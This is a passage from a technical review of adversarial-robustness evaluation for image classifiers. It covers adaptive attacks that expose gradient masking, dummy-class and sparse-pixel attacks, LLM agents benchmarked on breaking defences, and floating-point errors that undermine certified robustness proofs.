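One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Its designers meant it to mask gradients. A small change to the image can alter which outputs survive, and the network's scores then jump.

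Take a layer with two outputs that keeps only the larger. Let $s$ be the change to one pixel as a fraction of the budget, with

$$h_1 = 1 + 0.2s, \qquad h_2 = 0.95 + 1.2s, \qquad g = \phi_1 - 0.5\,\phi_2,$$

where $g$ is the correct logit minus the rival logit. On the original image the layer keeps $h_1$, so $g = 1$ with a slope of 0.2. The gradient tells the attacker to lower the pixel, and at $s = -1$ the network is still right, with $g = 0.8$. But if the attacker raises the pixel by just over 5% of the budget, $h_2$ overtakes $h_1$ and $g$ drops from about 1 to −0.5, which is an error.

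More steps don't help here, so the attack probably wasn't too short. More likely, the gradient is exact but describes only the stretch before the next jump. If so, comparing outputs at points further apart should reveal the right direction. Between $s = -0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, the measured slope is −7.6, which correctly indicates that the attacker should raise the pixel.

For the real defence, Tramèr and colleagues likewise changed how they optimised the loss. In Pintor and colleagues' later tests, APGD alone removed two thirds of the spurious robustness that their repaired attack exposed in k-winners-take-all. It also removed nearly all the accuracy of two more of the thirteen defences, the ensemble trained for diversity and the detector that checks how stable an answer is. By then, those two no longer needed their own attacks.

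### Two defences from 2024

The problems that Tramèr and colleagues described persisted after 2020. Carlini broke the SABRE defence by correcting one line of its evaluation code. The developers then added a new component, but that version contained a second mistake, and changing one more line broke it too. Finding these mistakes required reading the code. More gradient attacks would probably not have helped, because they would have received the same faulty gradient.

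Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines predictions from several layers of a network, each computed from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. They reported about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. They also noted that attacks on the model produced perturbations that looked to people like the target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. With standard adaptive techniques they brought the accuracy below 15%, so a gradient can evidently look sensible to a person and still be a poor guide for an attack.

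### An attack with the wrong objective

Dummy-class defences can defeat AutoAttack even if every gradient is correct. A network for $K$ classes gets $K$ extra outputs, one dummy for each real class. It learns to classify clean images of cats as "cat" and adversarially altered ones as "dummy cat". At test time the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that moves a cat image into the dummy class leaves the final prediction correct.

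Suppose that an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into either of two images with these logits:

| | Cat | Truck | Dummy cat | Dummy truck | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | cat, correct |
| Image 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | truck, wrong |

The ordinary margin loss, the largest other logit minus the correct one, is 2.5 for image 1 and 0.2 for image 2. The attack therefore prefers image 1, which doesn't fool the defence. The right objective treats a class and its dummy as one answer:

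$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) .$$

This is −2 for image 1 and 0.2 for image 2, so it selects the image that works.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, use a smoother version of this objective. It pushes the image away from the real class and its dummy at once, and puts more weight on whichever is ahead:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y+K\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

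Dividing by the logit gap Δ is the MIFPE rescaling described earlier. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the weight shifts, and a value of about 2 worked best for one of the models. With $c = 2$, if the correct logit is 0.5 above its dummy, the two terms get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With a very large $c$, the attack deals with only one of the two at a time and becomes weaker.

Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training, each combined with dummy classes, at a budget of 8/255. The short attack takes 100 steps. The long one takes 1,000 and also aims at particular wrong classes. Accuracy in per cent:

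| Training, with dummy classes | Clean | AutoAttack | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 56.73 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-100 | 72.29 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

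For the first model, at least 29 points of the AutoAttack figure were spurious. A separate chart by Yu and colleagues gives different values for PGD training with dummy classes on CIFAR-10: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the short attack and 26.42% under the long one. They do not explain why the two sets of figures differ, so the sets should not be combined. In both, the drop from AutoAttack to the long attack is about 30 points.

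The margin loss did worse than cross-entropy on the first model, leaving 73% accuracy compared with 63%. That fits the explanation, because the margin loss targets only the highest-scoring wrong output, which is usually the dummy. AutoAttack's variety doesn't help either, because its four attacks use different search methods but all look for an image where some other output scores higher than the correct one.

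An evaluator could replace each pair of logits with the larger of the two and then run AutoAttack on the ten remaining scores. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking this combined output isn't enough, but their main results don't include the test. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from correcting the objective and how much from the new loss.

The corrected figures suggest that dummy classes do not remove the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although the defence was presented as a way round it. In the earlier comparison of fast training methods, PGD training without dummy classes kept 44.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and MART without them kept 47% to 51% in two other studies. With dummy classes, PGD training keeps at most 29.5% and MART at most 39.8%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training details differ, but it suggests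 that dummy classes raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness.

### Attacks that change only a few pixels

Fixed suites exist for other budgets too. A pixel-sparse attacker can change at most $k$ pixels of an image, each to any value. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of a PGD-like attack called sPGD with a random search called Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why this test uses three attacks and whether one would be enough.

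A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny step, so its prediction can be badly wrong when a pixel changes completely, such as from black to white. At the images that a search visits, the study measured the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

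The gradient was more useful for other decisions. Once the search has picked a pixel, it can set each of the three colour channels to 0 or 1, which gives eight choices. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, using the signs of the gradient gave the best choice in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The gradient was also more useful for ranking which changed pixels to give up than for ranking new pixels to change. On four robust ImageNet models, the first ranking had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the truth, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for the second.

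These measurements led to an attack called GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search). It uses the gradient, with some randomness, to pick which pixels to try swapping and what values to give them, but keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. It doesn't try the same pixel again until it has kept a swap.

Testing each change against the true loss, and keeping only improvements, matters most. Suppose an attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels and must include at least 10 of the 50 that would help. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every change succeeds in at most one of about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. Without this rule, the attack failed on 9 to 29 more images in every hundred in the experiments.

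The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent for three models. The first was trained on adversarial examples generated by sPGD, and the other two are RobustBench entries trained against different kinds of attack.

| | sPGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with sPGD, 20 pixels | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet transformer, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
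| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 budgets, 20 pixels | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

An evaluator who used only sPGD on the first model would overstate its accuracy by at least 40 points. The effects of pixel changes predicted by the model's gradients were negatively correlated with the true effects. This is the hazard of adversarial training described earlier, in which a network can lower its loss by making the training attack fail.

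GRS was within one point of sparse-AutoAttack or stronger in 17 of the 18 main settings, and significantly stronger in 8, with less than half the computation. It was significantly weaker in one, the last row of the table. Running both attacks was stronger than running either alone, and reduced accuracy on the ImageNet transformer to 23.4%. So a single attack can replace most of a suite if it is designed not to rely blindly on the gradient, but each attack still breaks some images that the other misses.

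### Can software design the attack?

If programs could write tailored attacks, evaluators would not have to choose between the thoroughness of those attacks and the convenience of a standard suite. *Auto-ART* takes a modest step in this direction with a testing framework that screens models for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. It reports that 92% of the configurations the framework flagged did have masking. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the framework missed, which matters more here than how often its warnings were right.

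In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the whole job of attacking each defence. They searched a decade of preprints for defences with public code and selected 211 papers. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified implementations of known defences, written in short, clean code, from a self-study course on evaluating robustness.

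The language model receives the code, a working version of the defended classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none of them. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps, and counted how many of the 51 real implementations reached each:

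| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 15 | 31 | 18 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Succeed with one FGSM step | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Succeed with PGD | 6 | 11 | 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, failed most often before any attack began, because 20 defences never ran properly in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, and the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. These failures have more to do with programming than with insight.

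The model also lacked insight in the later steps. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient that added up the input pixels. It never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients, even though BPDA had been public for seven years. Giving it the paper that had already broken the defence did not help significantly. The agents could not form and test guesses about a failed attack, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

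On the simplified code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the defences, compared with about 12% of the real ones. A few months later, the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models:

| Defences broken (%) | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Opus 4 was barely better than the older model on the simplified code but more than twice as good on the real code. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so agents can probably do better now. But 100% is not a realistic target, because some of the defences may be too robust for any attack to halve their accuracy. Still, automation has already gone further than Tramèr and colleagues expected in 2020.

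### Comparability against reach

AutoAttack's main advantage is that its results don't depend on who runs it. Before 2020, each paper chose its own step size, number of steps and loss, so a defence could look good because its designers attacked it poorly. A fixed suite removes that variation, and it is easy enough to run that every defence paper can be expected to include it.

But running the same attack on two models doesn't make the results equally accurate. The first dummy-class model scores 58.61% under AutoAttack, which ranks it above a network with ordinary PGD training, but the tailored attack reverses that ranking. The suite's ranking holds only if it overestimates both models' robustness by similar amounts. This is a fair assumption for two adversarially trained networks, but a bad one if either changes what happens at test time.

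A successful tailored attack is conclusive because anyone can check the altered images on the original model. But when one fails, readers cannot easily tell whether the defence is robust or the attacker missed something. Designers also have little reason to try hard to break their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had survived an adaptive attack by their designers.

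Some defences may not need their own attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an attack optimised on one purifier also defeated eight others most of the time. The choice of purifier mattered, because examples made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion-based ones. The study did not test transfer between families, such as from adversarial training to purification. A good attack on one defence is therefore a sensible first test for a new defence in the same family, and reusing it takes much less skill than designing one from scratch. If the attack fails, the evaluator still has to find out why.

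## Can a proof of robustness also be a numerical artefact?

When a tailored attack fails, only a proof can show that no adversarial example exists. A certifier is a program that searches for such a proof for one image at a time. It doesn't follow the gradient that an attacker uses, so gradient masking cannot inflate its results. But most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while both the certifier and the model use arithmetic that rounds.

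### Closing in from both sides

Certified accuracy, $C(\varepsilon)$, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that a certifier has proved robust. If the proofs are right, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, to set against the upper bound from an attack:

$$C(\varepsilon) \le A(\varepsilon) \le \hat{A}_a(\varepsilon).$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images, all at one budget:

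| Step | Proved robust | Misclassified or broken | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the clean images | 0 | 150 | 850 | 0–85% |
| Short PGD attack | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0–60% |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 480 | 520 | 0–52% |
| Fast certifier | 380 | 480 | 140 | 38–52% |
| Exact verifier with a time limit | 440 | 510 | 50 | 44–49% |

If gradient masking had made both attacks fail on every input, the fast certifier would have left a range of 38–85%. Masking raises only the upper end of the range.

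If an image is proved robust but an attack breaks it within the same budget, at least one calculation is wrong. Attacking the certified images is therefore a useful check on the certifier.

### How certifiers work

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so a positive margin means the classification is right. An exact verifier searches for the lowest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce. A ReLU network is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off, so a verifier such as MIPVerify assigns a binary variable to each neuron that could be either and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. The image is robust if the lowest margin is positive, and if it is negative, the solver has found an adversarial example. The method is slow because each undetermined neuron can double the number of on/off combinations.

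Relaxation methods save time by allowing combinations of values that cannot occur. Suppose the margin is $1 + a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ both equal the same input, which ranges from −1 to 1. The margin is always 1, but a method that tracks only the range of each variable allows $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, so it computes a lower bound of −1 and cannot prove that the margin is positive.

Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit $L$ on how fast the margin can change as the image changes. The image is robust to every change of Euclidean length ε if

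$$\text{margin}(x) > L\,\varepsilon .$$

$L$ is a proven limit on how fast the margin can change, which the margin-to-gradient ratio lacked. For the two-pixel linear model with $c = 1$, the margin at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.2 and $L$ is $\sqrt{8}$, so the certified radius is $0.2/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.071$, which is the exact distance to the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these methods, notes that a certificate takes one forward pass once $L$ is known.

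For a deep network, the usual $L$ is the product of the layers' largest singular values, which can be far too large. If one layer multiplies $u$ by 10 and the next divides it by 10, while both leave $v$ unchanged, the two layers together change nothing, but the product is 10. Designers therefore favour orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and so have a condition number of 1.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, no change shorter than

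$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The certifier estimates $p$ by sampling, typically with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all the copies agree, it can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for L2 budgets.

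### Rounding at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, broke MIPVerify's proofs for ordinary networks that they had adversarially trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The budgets were 0.1 and 2/255. Their method has three steps:

1. Dim a test image until MIPVerify still proves it robust but would reject a slightly darker version. The target difference in the brightness factor is below 10⁻⁷, so the image lies just inside the verified region.
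2. Use the verifier to find a partner image within the budget whose margin is as low as possible. By the verifier's calculation this margin is positive, but only just.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the partner, and keep those that lower the margin in the real program without leaving the budget.

The last step works because a tiny change to the input alters the rounding errors in every layer, and these make the logits fluctuate almost at random. The errors also depend on how a program orders its sums. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the same convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on 32 images per dataset:

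| Implementation | MNIST images broken | CIFAR-10 images broken |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd (faster but less accurate) | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of 320 attempts succeeded. In the hardest successful case, the partner's margin in the real program was only 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ before the random search began. A proof of robustness can therefore hold for one implementation of a network but fail for another with the same weights.

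Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images instead. They moved each image towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For one handwritten 1, with pixels from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and they found an adversarial example at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

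For linear classifiers of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images when Jin and colleagues used the computer's rounded value for the length of each change, so some changes may have been slightly longer than the radius. When they instead required a guaranteed upper limit on the length to fit within the radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

They also attacked exact verification of an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. For each image, they found an adversarial example and used the verifier to check whether the network was robust to perturbations up to that example's distance from the image, again using the rounded length. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). β-CROWN, a relaxation method, wrongly certified 2.6% of images for a network with a single hidden neuron.

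The attack's highest success rate against randomised smoothing, 21.1%, is probably not mainly due to rounding. That rate came from votes over only 100 noisy copies of each image. It fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies, although more copies would not make the radius formula round more accurately. The attack also tried 1,000 variants of each image and counted a success if the vote on any of them was wrong, so an unlucky draw of noise could look like a broken certificate.

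### Networks built to deceive a verifier

If the attacker also designs the network, the numerical errors can be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is about 10¹⁷. Float64 numbers of that size are 16 apart, so $(\omega + 1) - \omega$ gives 0, while $(\omega - \omega) + 1$ gives 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but MIPVerify's solver does the sum in some other way and loses the 1.

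Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. When the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to its predicted digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always trigger the switch. The true adversarial error, the share of test images that the model misclassifies under some perturbation within the budget, was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

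Looking for suspiciously large weights, such as 10¹⁷, can miss the switch, because spreading the weight over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights worked nearly as well. A better defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two large terms then differ by about 10⁸ instead of cancelling, so the 1 no longer matters. In about half of the cases, this disables the switch permanently. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier found the problem on 98.3% of test images. The change did not affect the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

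Jia and Rinard's dimmed images did not expose false robustness proofs from CROWN, a relaxation method, because its conservative estimates left more room for rounding error. However, they built a network for which CROWN did give a false proof, so conservative estimates alone don't guarantee a correct one.

### A fingerprint in the noise

Smoothing relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, so that votes on one image give information about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, the copies may hardly overlap, because adding noise to a pixel rounds the result, and the lowest digits can reveal the pixel's original value.

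Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that exploits floating-point rounding. For a single pixel $x$, it computes $(x - a) + a$ with $a = 210/255$ and answers 1 if the result equals $x$ and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1. In floating-point arithmetic it is 1 for practically every noisy copy of $a$, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0, so the majority vote is 1 at $a$ and 0 at 0. These points are 0.82 apart, yet standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified that the vote would not change within a radius of 1.26 around $a$.

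They extended the trick to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified a radius of 3 for all 1,000 test images, yet every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

To fix this, Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before the classifier receives it. This removes the fingerprint, but the usual program for generating Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors. They therefore calculate the probability of each whole level to high precision and use random integers to draw levels directly. The one-line classifier then gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.82.

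The repair adds almost no computing time when the same noise is reused for every image. Certifying one image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 on CIFAR-10, and 8.67 instead of 8.65 on ImageNet. For ordinary CIFAR-10 models, certified accuracy changed by at most two images in 500.

### How serious are these failures?

The largest errors all require a network that someone has built or altered for the purpose:

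| Work | Network | Image | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | ordinary linear classifier | test image | about 10⁻¹³ in a radius of 334 |
| Jia and Rinard | ordinary | dimmed to the edge of the proof | margins up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zombori and colleagues | contains a hidden switch | test image | 4.38% reported, 100% true |
| Voráček and Hein | built from the test set | test image | radius 3 certified, true radius below 1 |

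*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests both situations with a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. On three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, for points next to the decision boundary. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

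Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the network's signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. After the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

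Rounding is therefore unlikely to noticeably change the certified accuracy that researchers measure on their own honestly trained float32 models. A regulator certifying a model from an untrusted supplier has much more reason to worry about it. Rounding errors are also larger at lower precision. In float16, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009.

### What sound rounding costs

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not enough, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier whose certificates failed even after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a pair of limits and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The lower limit of the computed radius is then safe. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers stopped working.

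A sound certificate also has to allow for rounding inside the network. Suppose that rounding can shift a margin by at most $D$ anywhere within the budget. The computed margin at $x$ may be too high by $D$, the true margin can fall by $L\varepsilon$ on the way to another image, and the computed margin there may be too low by $D$. It is therefore enough to require

$$\text{computed margin}(x) > L\,\varepsilon + 2D .$$

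Murray's certifier refines this idea. It also computes an upper bound on each layer's largest singular value, because a common method, power iteration, approaches that value from below and could make $L$ too small. The certifier takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the model's rounding errors in float64 before deployment recovered most of the loss.

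An older rounding-aware verifier, ERAN's GPUPoly, certified almost nothing in float32 on four of the five image models Murray compared. So the number of certifications a method loses by accounting for rounding depends heavily on how tightly it can bound the rounding error. Murray's theory covers only networks without rounding in their activation functions, which excludes sigmoids. He checked the proofs by computer, but the program that runs the certifier is separate and unverified.

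Jia and Rinard point out that such a guarantee applies only to the implementation it assumes, so switching to Winograd convolutions or bfloat16 afterwards can invalidate it. They suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse, evenly spaced values so that a final rounding step removes all numerical error, but training robust networks of this kind is less well understood.

### Why certified accuracy remains far below attacked accuracy

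The sound version of smoothing gave these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.8σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate even on unaltered images.

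The certified radii are Euclidean lengths, while most attacked accuracies are measured with a limit on the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows perturbations of length up to 1.74, as in the section on diffusion purification, so the last model's certified accuracy at that limit is between 11% and 18%. RobustBench's leading entries of 2024 kept a far higher 73% to 76% under AutoAttack, but these are different models, so the two ranges are not lower and upper bounds on any one model's true robust accuracy.

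*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks to one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. It reports the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, an improvement of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 budget of 1. That budget is too small to cover every change of 4/255 per pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image, which would take a radius of about 6. DiffPure and GDMP kept 30% to 33% accuracy at 4/255 in the attacks described earlier.

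Part of the gap comes from converting between norms, since a sphere large enough to contain every allowed per-pixel change also contains many changes that exceed the budget. Another part comes from loose bounds. Voráček and Hein put the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound for typical deep networks between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, which makes the certified radius practically zero. Constraining the network can avoid this, but it has made the data harder to fit. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as their models grew, so this part of the gap may shrink.

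The rest may be adversarial examples that attacks have missed. Exact verification could check this for each image, but it was so slow that Jia and Rinard tested only 32 images per dataset, on four-layer networks.
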